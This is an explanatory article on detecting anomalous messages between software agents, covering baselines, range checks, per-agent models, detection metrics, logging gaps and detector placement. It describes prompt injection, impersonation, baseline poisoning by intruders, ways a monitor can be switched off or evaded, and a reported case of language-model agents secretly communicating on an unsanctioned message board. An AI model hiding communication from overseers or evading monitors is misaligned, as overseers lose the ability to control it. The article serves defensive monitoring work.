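# Detecting anomalies in messages between AI agents with baselines, range checks and per-agent models

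## Agents, messages and anomalies

Anomaly detection is the search for data that departs from an expected pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, and network operators use it to find intruders. The same methods apply to the messages that automated agents send each other. A wrong number or a strange request in a message may be the first outward sign that an agent has a fault or that an attacker controls it.

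An agent is a program that decides and acts on its own towards a goal. Some agents run on a language model, but many do not. *Communication Robustness in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems based on Controlled Self-Organization* (Frost, 2026) describes agents as independent entities that perceive their surroundings, respond to changes and interact with other agents, none of which requires language. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines the newer kind more narrowly, as a language model with memory of earlier turns, plans that run over several actions, and the means to act through tools or other agents.

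A message is one communication from an agent to another agent or to a tool. It has content and metadata. The metadata is what an observer can know without reading the content: sender, receiver, time and size.

The simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, is a good example of language-model agents exchanging messages. Agents acting for customers search for a business, ask it questions in free text, receive structured order proposals and send payments. One message may be a question about free parking and the next a payment for a stated amount. The market's protocol fixes only the form of the requests, so a simple program with hard-coded rules can send exactly the same request as a language model. An observer therefore can't tell from a well-formed order which kind of agent sent it.

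Energy-control agents exchange much simpler messages. In one protocol that Frost describes, an agent that forecasts a power shortage sends its neighbours a demand notification. A neighbour with spare power replies with an offer and passes any part of the request it cannot meet to its own neighbours. The first agent sends acceptances for a set of offers that covers the shortage, and each chosen neighbour checks that it can still deliver before it acknowledges. *Detecting and Analyzing Agent Communication Anomalies in Distributed Energy System Control* (Frost, Heiken and colleagues, 2024) uses this protocol for agents that manage batteries. The content of each message includes its type and a power value, with no conversational text.

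The running example is a simpler, invented case in which a buying agent sends orders to a supplier's agent. Each order has four fields: item, quantity, unit price and total. The buying agent usually orders about 100 units, and a typical order is for 100 filter cartridges at $4.00 each, for a total of $400.00. The buying agent might run on a language model or on fixed rules, but for most purposes the difference does not matter.

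### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a message, or a pattern of messages, that departs from what is normal for its sender or system. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), divides anomalies into three types: point, contextual and collective. The orders can illustrate each type.

An order for 10,000 cartridges is a point anomaly. It is very different from every order the buying agent has sent, and we can tell it is odd without knowing anything else about it. Most research on anomaly detection deals with point anomalies.

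Suppose the buying agent orders 300 units in the last week of every quarter to restock. The same order two weeks earlier is a contextual anomaly, unusual only because of when it arrives. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week, but $1,000 in Christmas week. Spending $1,000 in a week in July stands out, although the amount itself has occurred before. They separate the attributes that define the context (here the date) from the attributes being judged (here the quantity). A detector that receives quantities without dates cannot find this sort of anomaly. The sender can also be part of the context. An order for 100 units is normal from this buying agent but strange from one that always orders five. Some card-fraud systems use this kind of context by comparing each payment with the cardholder's own history, and per-agent models use it by learning from the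 messages of one agent only.

A collective anomaly is harder to catch. The buying agent orders 100 cartridges every ten minutes all afternoon. Each order has the usual item, quantity, price and total, so a detector that scores messages separately, on their content alone, will pass them all.

Frost and colleagues produced this pattern on purpose with their battery agents. They manipulated one agent to regularly open negotiations when it had no scheduling problem to solve. Each request was of a kind the agents send all the time, but the other agents forwarded and answered the requests and reserved power that nobody needed. One needless negotiation a minute roughly doubled the number of messages, and one every 15 minutes raised it by about a quarter.

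Language-model agents may fail because they take steps in the wrong order. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an old appointment until the agent has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call succeeds, so an ordinary log shows nothing wrong. Chu makes the same point about attacks on such agents, which can cause harm by combining actions that the agent is permitted to take individually.

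### Departures and their causes

Suppose that the buying agent sends an order for 1,000 cartridges, ten times the usual number. At least four explanations are possible:

- **Attack.** An intruder has taken over the buying agent, or has altered the order on its way to the supplier.
- **Fault.** A software update has changed the unit of the quantity field from boxes of ten to single cartridges.
- **Model error.** The agent runs on a language model, which misread a stock report or made up a figure.
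- **Legitimate change.** The company has opened a second plant and needs more cartridges.

In all four cases, the order is for the same 1,000 units at $4.00, with a total of $4,000.00. A detector computes its result from this message and earlier ones, so if the history is also the same, it must give the same result each time. Telling the cases apart requires information from elsewhere, such as a log of software changes, a new contract or a call to the purchasing department.

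The same problem appears in the energy literature. *Distributed Anomaly Detection in Modern Power Systems* (2024) divides anomalies into malicious and accidental ones, a distinction that matters a great deal for what an operator does next. But Frost lists several attacks that all result in corrupted data, including malware and an attacker posing as a legitimate participant, and notes that environmental conditions may also cause disruptions. Frost therefore studies the effects of incidents rather than each incident in detail, which seems right for anyone who can see only the messages.

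Language-model agents introduce further causes of anomalies. Wang and colleagues list hallucination, in which the model produces unfounded content, and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a text steer the agent that reads it. They also describe a refund system in which one agent outputs the wrong field names and a second agent passes the data on to the payment service. The service rejects the second agent's request, so the anomaly appears there even though the first agent caused it.

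Wang and colleagues define an anomaly differently, as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. An event can meet one definition but not the other. A justified order for 1,000 cartridges departs from normal but disrupts nothing. Wang and colleagues also describe an expenses agent that classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, while the record of its steps looks entirely normal. The methods below detect departures from normal, so they will flag some harmless novelties and miss failures that look routine.

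An attacker can exploit the second weakness. Chandola and colleagues point out that adversaries adapt to make their actions appear normal, and an intruder who orders 115 cartridges instead of 1,000 may go undetected. Harmless new patterns are less of a problem because the operator can add them to the record of normal behaviour once someone has checked them, though deciding what belongs in that record is itself difficult.

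### Range checks, baselines and learned models

A range check is a fixed rule that a value must lie between stated limits. The supplier might accept quantities from 1 to 500 and hold everything else for review. The rule needs no training, and anyone can see why it stopped an order. It would stop the order for 10,000 cartridges, but not the order for 300 in the wrong week or the afternoon of repeated orders. The limits may come from a contract or from past data. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) used past data to judge how an attack affected a group of energy agents. It took the lowest and highest values from normal operation as the limits for measures such as the number of messages exchanged.

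A baseline is a record or summary of normal past behaviour, used for comparison with new messages. Suppose the buying agent's past orders average 100 units with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. An order for 150 passes the range check but is five standard deviations above the average, so it is worth investigating. Separate baselines for ordinary weeks and the last week of the quarter would account for the restocking orders, and a baseline for the number of orders per hour would reveal the busy afternoon.

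The idea of a statistical profile for each subject goes back to Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International. According to the book chapter *A Historical Perspective*, James P. Anderson had already written in a 1980 report for a classified customer that audit records, the logs of activity on a computer, could help to identify misuse. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published as a journal article in 1987, turned this into a general design. Its hypothesis is that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in the audit records. The system keeps profiles, each of which describes how a subject behaves towards an object, using a metric and a statistical model of that metric. When a new audit record arrives, the system matches it with the right profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports any anomaly.

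Denning made the model independent of any particular computer system or type of intrusion, and it applies to agents with little change. The buying agent is the subject and the supplier's agent is the object. Units per order could be one metric and orders per hour another, and the stored messages replace the audit records. The early prototype that SRI began in 1985 used statistics alongside fixed rules.

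Learned models handle cases where nobody can specify in advance which combinations of item, quantity, price and timing are normal. A supervised model learns from examples labeled "normal" or "anomalous". Labeling takes a lot of work, and new kinds of anomaly have no labeled examples. A one-class model learns only from normal examples and scores how far a new message departs from them. (Chandola and colleagues call this setting semisupervised, while Frost calls it unsupervised.) One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal messages, it rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can measure how unusual a message is. The training data may come from one agent, which gives a per-agent model, or from all agents together, which gives a system-wide model.

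### Measuring how well a detector works

Many detectors give each message an anomaly score, a number that measures how unusual the message is. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every message whose score reaches it. A range check gives a yes or no instead of a score. Testing either kind of detector on messages whose true status is known produces four counts. The counts below are from an invented test on 1,000 orders.

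| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anomalous orders | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal orders | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 anomalous messages and 45 of 900 normal ones. Its recall, the share of anomalous messages that it flags, is 80 / 100 = 0.80. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are anomalous, is 80 / (80 + 45) = 0.64. Its false-positive rate, the share of normal messages that it flags, is 45 / 900 = 0.05. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged messages that are normal, which is 45 / 125 = 0.36. Precision drops when anomalies are rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

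F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays low if either is low, and the battery experiment shows why that is useful. When the manipulated agent opened a needless negotiation every minute, a system-wide autoencoder raised no false alarms (precision 1.0) but missed nearly every anomaly (recall 0.02), for an F1 of 0.04. When the negotiations came every 15 minutes, a different type of detector, working only on the manipulated agent's messages, found every anomaly (recall 1.0), but more than four in five of its flags were false (precision 0.18), for an F1 of 0.31.

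Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here, as Frost also warns. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 0.935, but a detector that never flags anything would score 0.90.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two anomalous orders score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one anomalous and one normal order. The anomalous order scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or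 about 0.83. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the messages, but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

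## Recording messages and turning them into data

Before a detector can score a message, a program has to capture it and turn it into a row of data, with one column for each property the detector uses. A mistake in this step can look like an anomaly later or hide a real one.

### From an order to a row

Suppose the buying agent sends its usual order for 100 filter cartridges. The recorder stores an exact copy of the message, the time the agent sent it and the time it arrived. It keeps an exact copy because parsers have bugs, and a corrected parser needs the original text to rebuild the old rows.

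Next, the recorder has to establish who sent the order. A name in the message proves little, since any program can write "buying agent" in that field. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) lists impersonation among the threats to language-model agents that share a conversation. A digital signature is better evidence. The buying agent signs each order with a secret key, and the recorder checks the signature before it adds the order to that agent's history. Otherwise an impostor's orders would gradually change what counts as normal for the real agent. But a signature shows only that somebody used the key. An intruder who has taken over the buying agent will sign every order correctly, so detecting the intruder requires other evidence.

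When agents pass requests along, as the battery agents do, the recorder should store both the immediate sender and the agent that made the original request.

The recorder then parses the order. In structured form, the order has labeled fields, and parsing is little more than copying them. As free text, the same order might read: "Please send ten boxes of filter cartridges at $4 each, $400 in total." A box holds ten cartridges. Both versions should produce the same row:

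| Column | Structured order | Sentence | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Item | filter cartridge | "filter cartridges" | filter cartridge |
| Quantity (cartridges) | 100 | "ten boxes" | 100 |
| Price per cartridge ($) | 4.00 | "$4 each" | 4.00 |
| Total ($) | 400.00 | "$400 in total" | 400.00 |
| Delay (seconds) | arrival time minus sending time | same | 0.4 |
| Orders in the past hour | count from stored orders | same | 1 |

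The sentence takes more work. The program has to turn "ten" into 10, multiply by ten because the unit is a box, and work out that "each" means each cartridge, not each box.

The last two columns come from metadata. A delay is only meaningful if both clocks agree. If the buying agent's clock runs two seconds fast, a delay of 0.4 seconds comes out as −1.6. A count depends on the period it covers. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype for language-model agents checks for more than eight messages from one sender within ten seconds, so it would miss the buying agent's orders, sent every ten minutes all afternoon. It also checks for unusual message length. The sentence above has 13 words, and a detector should compare that length only with the lengths of other free-text orders.

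### Where extraction goes wrong

A program that searches only for digits will skip a quantity written as "ten" and may instead take the last number in the sentence, such as 400. The extractor in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning in several languages, handles decimal commas language by language but ignores numbers written as words. Separators can also cause errors. In German, 1.000 means one thousand, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extraction function that always treats the point as a decimal sign, so it would read a German order for 1.000 cartridges as an order for one.

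A parser can also be too strict. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave language models the same problems with the quantities written in different ways. Many of the apparent failures were correct answers in a form the parser did not accept, such as 8.23 × 10³. A recorder with the same flaw would report valid messages as malformed.

Unit errors are probably the most dangerous, because the result still looks plausible. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which concerns data collected from scientific papers, describes a program that changed the unit label without converting the number. The same bug would turn "ten boxes" (100 cartridges) into 10 cartridges. That is nine standard deviations below the buying agent's average of 100, so the detector would raise a false alarm. Worse, the bug could hide an attack. If an intruder ordered 100 boxes (1,000 cartridges)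 and the program recorded 100 cartridges, the quantity would look normal and only the $4,000 total would look abnormal.

Language models handle varied wording better, but they also make unit errors. In Atta-Duncan's word problems, Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0% correctly with the original units and 69.9% when the same quantities appeared in smaller units. It gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten. If an agent attaches a scanned document, a model can also misread the text. *OCR or Not?* (2026) gives examples of a model reading the unit in "8.00 Pcs" as "Im" and the part number KL-840I as KL-8401.

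*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested number extraction more directly by asking ten small open models to find figures in US company filings and quote the text that contained them. Their overall accuracy was 79.2% for current figures in the main financial statements but only 41.4% for numbers in prose. An automatic checker tested whether each quote was genuine and included the number, but 944 wrong answers passed, and 57% of those had the wrong scale or unit. Letting the models retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. All of these models fit on one consumer graphics card, and larger ones would probably do better, but an operator who needs a model to read every message may well choose a small one to save money.

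Storing the original words beside the number, such as "ten boxes" beside 100, helps a person check the conversion. Nandula's results show that a quote containing the number is not enough, and Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require the words that state the unit. If the message contains no quantity, the field should stay empty. Nandula's models sometimes produced a figure that was not on the page, and 73 of these figures passed every check.

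If the operator controls the format, the better solution is to require structured orders and keep free text for conversation, much as the Magentic marketplace does. A language model can still put the wrong number in a field, but the recorder will then store the same number that the supplier acts on.

A message's wording can also be turned into data with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A detector can use embeddings to detect when the buying agent starts asking about passwords. But embeddings represent quantities poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with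 50% for guessing.

That task is harder than what a detector needs, which is only that the embedding of an order for 10,000 cartridges be far from that of an order for 100. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) is more relevant because it found that, for 19 of 24 models, similarity followed how numbers are written more closely than their size. For example, 100 shares more characters with 1000 than with 99. Quantities therefore need their own columns, even when the whole message is also embedded.

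### Four levels of information

An observer can often access only part of this row. *The Role of Architectures and Information Availability for Anomaly Detection* (Frost and Nieße, 2025) defines four levels of information for energy-control agents, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

Level 1 consists of the sender and time of each message. This is enough to detect the afternoon of repeated orders, an order at three in the morning or an agent that has stopped sending messages. Level 2 adds delays and traffic data, which can reveal the late or missing messages caused by a denial-of-service attack, where an attacker floods the network with requests. Neither level includes the quantity ordered, so an order for 10,000 cartridges looks the same as an order for 100.

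Level 3 adds the content of the message, including any manipulated numbers. Level 4 adds information about the sender that is not in the message, such as its technical limits, its current state, or forecasts of weather and demand. Suppose the agent for a wind turbine offers 3 megawatts of power. Level 3 data can show that this is more than the agent usually offers, but only level 4 data can show that the turbine can produce at most 2. A forecast of calm weather would make even an offer of 1.5 megawatts suspicious. For the buying agent, level 4 might include the size of the company's warehouse.

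In principle, a false number could also leave traces at the lower levels, because other agents respond differently to a false power value, which changes how long the negotiation takes. Frost and Nieße tested detection without message content, and it performed very poorly.

Encryption and privacy rules can make the higher levels unavailable. If two agents encrypt their messages, an observer without the key cannot read the content but can usually still record which machines are communicating, when, and roughly how much they send. Privacy rules may restrict access to data even when nothing is encrypted. Energy agents often share only selected information and keep the details of a household's devices or a plant's constraints private. Level 4 may then be available only at the agent itself, though a company that operates several wind plants may have this data for all of them.

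Frost and Nieße propose using a central observer to monitor the whole system, possibly without access to message content, and a local observer at each agent to analyse the content and any other local data. Local observers can report anomalies to a controller without sharing the private data behind them.

### Where the detector sits

A detector can run beside one agent (a "sidecar"), in a gateway that all messages pass through, or as a passive listener that receives copies. The table draws on Gosmar and Dahl's comparison for language-model agents, but the trade-offs should be similar for other kinds of agent.

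| Position | Messages it receives | Delay it adds | Can it block a message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent | Those to and from that agent | Low | Yes, for that agent |
| Gateway | All that pass through it | Potentially higher, as it can become a bottleneck | Yes, for every agent behind it |
| Passive listener | All on the shared channel | Minimal | No, it can only raise an alert |

A detector beside the buying agent can read orders before encryption and may have access to level 4 data. It cannot see the rest of the system, so it would miss several agents each placing a slightly larger order at the same time. It also runs on the same machine as the agent, so an intruder who controls that machine may be able to switch it off.

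A gateway avoids that weakness and applies the same rules to every agent, but if it fails, all communication may stop. It also needs access to the decrypted messages to check their content. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a gateway of this type for language-model agents, called an agent mesh. The mesh sits between agents and the tools they use, enforces the permissions set for the application and produces a record for later audits.

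Sending messages through a gateway need not add much delay. Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement in which the communication protocol added about 7.2 milliseconds to each handoff between language-model agents, or 0.11% of the total running time. The delay depends mostly on the check, which can take well under a millisecond for a simple rule and several seconds for a language model on a laptop.

Whether a passive listener is good enough depends on how quickly a message causes harm. If the supplier ships orders the next morning, an alert five minutes after an order for 10,000 cartridges leaves time to cancel. A payment that goes through immediately needs a detector that can block it. Operators can also use a gateway for the most dangerous messages and a listener to detect patterns across the whole system.

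### What current logs contain

Many operators will start from logs they already have. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* allow the record of a call to a language-model agent to include the agent's identifier, name and version, a conversation identifier, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The application supplies the agent's name, so the name does not prove the agent's identity.

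Recording message content is optional, and the conventions warn that the content is likely to include personal information. An operator who has not turned this on would learn that somebody called the buying agent at 14:20 and how many tokens the agent used, but not that it ordered 100 cartridges. This is roughly level 2. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, describes the conventions as still in development and advises users to keep track of versions.

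Research systems have similar gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly cover what happens inside one agent, such as calls to models and tools, but cover messages between agents, which matter most here, less consistently. Few logs include permissions, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the buying agent had authority to order 1,000 cartridges.

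Most of the logging systems in the survey run inside the agent's own software, where they have access to the task and its context. A few, such as AgentSight, run outside it. AgentSight monitors a language-model agent through the operating system and the software that encrypts its traffic. This requires no change to the agent, but someone then has to work out which agent and task each recorded event belongs to.

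Converting logs from several agents to one format may not make them comparable. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that records with the same structure may still differ in meaning. For example, two buying agents can both have a field named "quantity" when one counts boxes and the other cartridges.

A detector can examine only the channels that someone records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) described language-model agents that were supposed to work in isolation but communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Operators can reduce unrecorded communication by blocking every route that the recorder does not cover. Shared folders, databases and software caches count as routes, because agents can pass messages through any place where one can write and another can read.

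## Defining normal behaviour for one agent

Once the messages are recorded, the operator has to decide what is normal for the agent that sent them. The operator can use the agent's documents, its past behaviour or the behaviour of similar agents, but these may disagree. Suppose a contract lets the buying agent order up to 500 cartridges at a time, its past orders are all close to 100, and buying agents at similar plants often order 350. An order for 350 is then within the contract and ordinary for similar plants, but very unusual for this agent.

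### Documents, history and peers

An agent's documents set out its role, permissions and any limits. They exist before the agent sends its first message. An intruder who misbehaves slowly might shift what a history-based detector treats as normal, but cannot change the documents this way.

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build detectors for language-model agents. A program turns the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration into a profile. The profile lists the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools and data it may use, and what it must refuse. Where the documents conflict, company policy overrides the role and the role overrides the configuration. For example, if the developer's settings let the buying agent order laptops but company policy forbids it, the profile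 forbids it too.

One detector was tested on more than 10,000 runs in AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents that use tools. With no information about the agent's job, it reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the agent's raw configuration raised this to 0.897, and the profile raised it to 0.949, so about half the gain came from the configuration alone. The profile made a bigger difference in a separate test on sorting requests before the agent acted on them. For harmless requests outside the agent's job, F1 rose from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile.

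Copty and colleagues assume that the documents are genuine, but not that they are complete, which they rarely will be. An intruder who orders 450 cartridges stays within the contract, and no document mentions that the agent usually orders 100. Documents can also be wrong. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes checking an agent's documented behaviour against 30 days of measurements. In its example, an agent documented to respond in under 200 milliseconds takes 220. The cause might be an overloaded server or tampering, or the documented time may have been too low from the start.

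The agent's history shows habits that nobody wrote down. If its past orders average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the order for 450 is 35 standard deviations above average. History can also show the order in which an agent usually does things. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned normal sequences of tool calls from past runs of language-model agents in healthcare and corporate procurement. An agent can often do the same task in several valid orders. A clinic agent, for example, may refer a patient to orthopedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. The program therefore works out which tools must come first and which can swap places. It reached an F1 of 0.93 in healthcare and 0.96 in procurement. However, the data had 300 anomalies for every 1,300 normal runs, far more than most operators will see, so precision in practice would probably be lower.

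A history also shows when an agent does something for the first time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes checking people for a new device or activity at an hour when they almost never work, and software for a new communication partner or a new outside destination. The buying agent's first message to a bank's agent deserves attention even if its content is ordinary.

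An agent's history shows only what it did, which may not be what it should have done. Comparing the agent with similar ones can expose a fault that has been there from the start. If nine buying agents pay about $4.00 a cartridge and the tenth has always paid $40.00, the tenth agent's price looks normal against its own history but is about ten times what the others pay.

Choosing the peers is difficult. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026), which studied ordinary computer processes rather than AI agents, criticised earlier detectors for using groups that were too broad. The programs cat, which typically reads files, and nginx, which handles network traffic, are both "processes" but behave quite differently. *ProvAgent* groups processes by name, and its system outperformed six earlier detectors on public attack data. Comparing the buying agent with every agent that purchases anything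 would also make the group too broad. However, narrow groups have fewer members, and peers can all go wrong together. If ten buying agents run on the same language model and an update makes them all double their orders, each one still matches the group.

Operators can combine these standards. Sentinel, a security product from Microsoft, draws its baselines from an account's own history, its peers and the whole organisation. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors the servers that provide tools to language-model agents, combines a server's history with the tool's description. It uses a language model to compare the server's recent behaviour with an earlier period and score the change from 1 to 5. It tells the model to give high scores only to changes that conflict with the description or have risky side effects. This should prevent many false alarms, though an intruder can escape detection if the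 description is vague.

### How much history to use

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. That covers each day of the week at least twice, but even a four-week baseline would usually miss the buying agent's quarterly restocking.

How far back a baseline should go depends on the question. Microsoft Sentinel uses the past 10 days to decide whether an action is uncommon for a user, and the past 180 days to decide whether the user has ever done it before. A short window keeps up with changing habits, but it makes infrequent actions look new.

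Days alone are a poor way to set the learning period for an agent, since one agent may send a message a day and another thousands an hour. One of Microsoft's sign-in checks learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Ten logins might take a person several days, but a busy agent could send ten messages in a second, all about the same task. For agents, it seems safer to require both a minimum time and a minimum number of messages.

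The number of messages a baseline needs depends on what it has to capture. An average needs relatively few. For n independent orders with standard deviation s, the average has a typical error of s/√n, so 25 orders with a standard deviation of 10 give the average to within about 2 units. Estimating the standard deviation takes more orders. For roughly bell-shaped data, its typical relative error is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 24% for 10 orders and 7% for 100. Capturing rare behaviour takes the most. If 1% of the agent's legitimate orders are for a special valve, a baseline of n orders has a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing none of them, which is 37% for 100 orders and 5% for 300. These figures assume independent orders. Retries of a failed order are not independent, so 25 of them give the operator little more information than a single order would.

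A baseline for a language-model agent also requires repeated runs of the same task. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which identifies web-browsing agents by their behaviour, ran each agent 30 times because single runs were noisy. Ten runs may be too few. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran each task ten times to measure how consistently agents chose their tools, and comparing two halves of the data gave a correlation of only 0.66.

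### Splitting the baseline by context

Suppose the buying agent places large orders only before holidays, when the supplier closes. In a year it sends 250 ordinary orders that average 100 cartridges and 10 pre-holiday orders that average 300. Each group has a standard deviation of 10 cartridges.

A single baseline for all 260 orders has an average of about 108 and a standard deviation of about 40. An order for 300 is 4.8 standard deviations above average, so it could raise a false alarm before every holiday. Worse, an order for 180 on an ordinary day is only 1.8 standard deviations above average and would probably pass, although the agent has never ordered an amount close to that.

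Using separate baselines for days before a holiday and all other days fixes both problems. Before a holiday, 300 is exactly average. On any other day, 300 is 20 standard deviations above average, and 180 is 8 standard deviations above.

The drawback is that each part has less data. The item, the supplier and the time of day may matter too. If the agent buys four items from three suppliers, in the morning or the afternoon, and spreads its orders evenly, the numbers shrink quickly:

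| Baseline split by | Parts | Ordinary orders in each part | Pre-holiday orders in each part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Holiday | 2 | 250 | 10 |
| Holiday, item | 8 | 63 | 2.5 |
| Holiday, item, supplier | 24 | 21 | 0.8 |
| Holiday, item, supplier, time of day | 48 | 10 | 0.4 |

With all four splits, most of the pre-holiday parts are empty, and any order that belongs in one of them looks unprecedented. The operator should therefore split only where the agent's behaviour differs. If the agent orders the same quantities in the morning and the afternoon, splitting a quantity baseline by time of day does not improve it. When a part contains few orders, the operator can also use an estimate from a larger part. For example, ten pre-holiday orders give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, but the operator could use the one from the 250 ordinary orders if there is reason to think the spread is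 similar.

The context should come from a source that the sender does not control, such as the supplier's own calendar. If each order instead has a field for "holiday order", an intruder can tick it in any week of the year.

### Bad data in the baseline

Before computing a baseline, the operator should remove test orders, duplicates, rows corrupted by a parser bug and messages from known incidents, since even one extreme value can distort an average. But the operator should not remove a message just because its value is unusual. Deleting every order above 200, for example, will also delete the pre-holiday orders, and the next one the agent sends will trigger a false alarm.

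A baseline is contaminated if it includes anomalous messages that the operator has mistaken for normal ones and so hasn't removed. Suppose an intruder has controlled the buying agent since its first day and adds a small order every Friday for delivery to a different address. The detector will learn to treat the Friday order as normal, and may raise an alert if the orders stop. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes a similar problem in security logs, where malicious programs imitate legitimate users. Their activity can be so steady that a learned model treats it as "statistically normal", even though no human could plausibly work that way.

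Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. In the model that Liu and colleagues designed, new runs can add relations between tools but cannot cancel earlier ones. This preserves rare but valid sequences, but the model will also keep accepting any malicious sequence that gets into the training data, no matter how many good runs follow.

Yan and colleagues assume a short clean period at the start. An operator can test that assumption by checking a sample of the baseline against independent records. Comparing orders with approved purchase requests, for example, would reveal the Friday orders. The operator can also check the baseline against the contract and the agent's peers, because an intruder who controls one agent's history does not usually control those.

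### Agents that are hard to profile

A new agent has no history. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) describes a "Learning Mode" in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that suppresses behavioural alerts for agents with too little history, both when they are new and after a period of inactivity. A separate detection runs in parallel to catch malicious behaviour while an agent is still new. Suppressing the behavioural alerts avoids many false alarms, but orders that are unusual but not clearly malicious may get through. A supplier could reduce that risk by setting tighter limits at first, such as 150 units per order until the agent has sent 100 orders, and by using a baseline built from similar buying agents' messages. The new agent's own messages can gradually replace theirs.

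If a language-model agent does many kinds of work, such as ordering parts, answering complaints and booking travel, a single baseline will exclude hardly anything, even with plenty of history. In experiments on energy-storage agents, the detectors failed because the agents' behaviour was so varied. Splitting the baseline by task helps if the recorder can identify the task reliably, for example from the tool that the agent calls. Otherwise it may be better to give each job to a separate agent with its own identity.

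Language models cause a different difficulty because they can answer the same request differently each time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents 8,000 times across four models and found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions for every ten runs on identical input. Yagubyan's 1,140 runs covered six models and 19 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and valuing inventory. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The final text matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Arguments scored 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

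A baseline built on tool sequences and parsed fields is therefore much more likely to work than one built on exact wording, which would flag nearly everything. *AgentAssay* (2026) supports this approach. It summarised each run in 20 to 40 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, and found in preliminary experiments that the runs varied in only three to eight independent ways.

Yagubyan found no link between varying arguments and failure, since many of the differences were trivial, such as the format of a date. Careful parsing removes these differences. But the quantity in an order is also an argument, and it matters if an agent asks for 100 cartridges on one run and 130 on the next. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may vary less.

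Some legitimate actions are too rare to appear in any baseline, such as an order for 450 cartridges after a flood. The operator can enter planned events in a calendar, but after a flood someone has to check and confirm the order. Whether an action is rare also depends on whose behaviour the baseline describes. Sophos, a security company, examined a week of data from Windows computers in June 2026 and found AI agents setting off rules that block suspicious behaviour. Most of the hits involved accessing credentials or running code. Sophos does not call this activity malicious. It may be routine for an agent even if the computer's owner would hardly ever do it, which is a good reason to keep separate baselines for the agent and the owner.

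### What current systems keep

In a survey of research up to April 2026, Chu concludes that current frameworks for deploying language-model agents do not maintain behavioural baselines across sessions. A session is one continuous conversation or piece of work. A detector that restarts each session can detect a change in the buying agent's behaviour during a conversation, but not that its orders have grown by 2% every week since March. Chu adds that a baseline has to be specific to each deployment, so a vendor can't supply a ready-made one.

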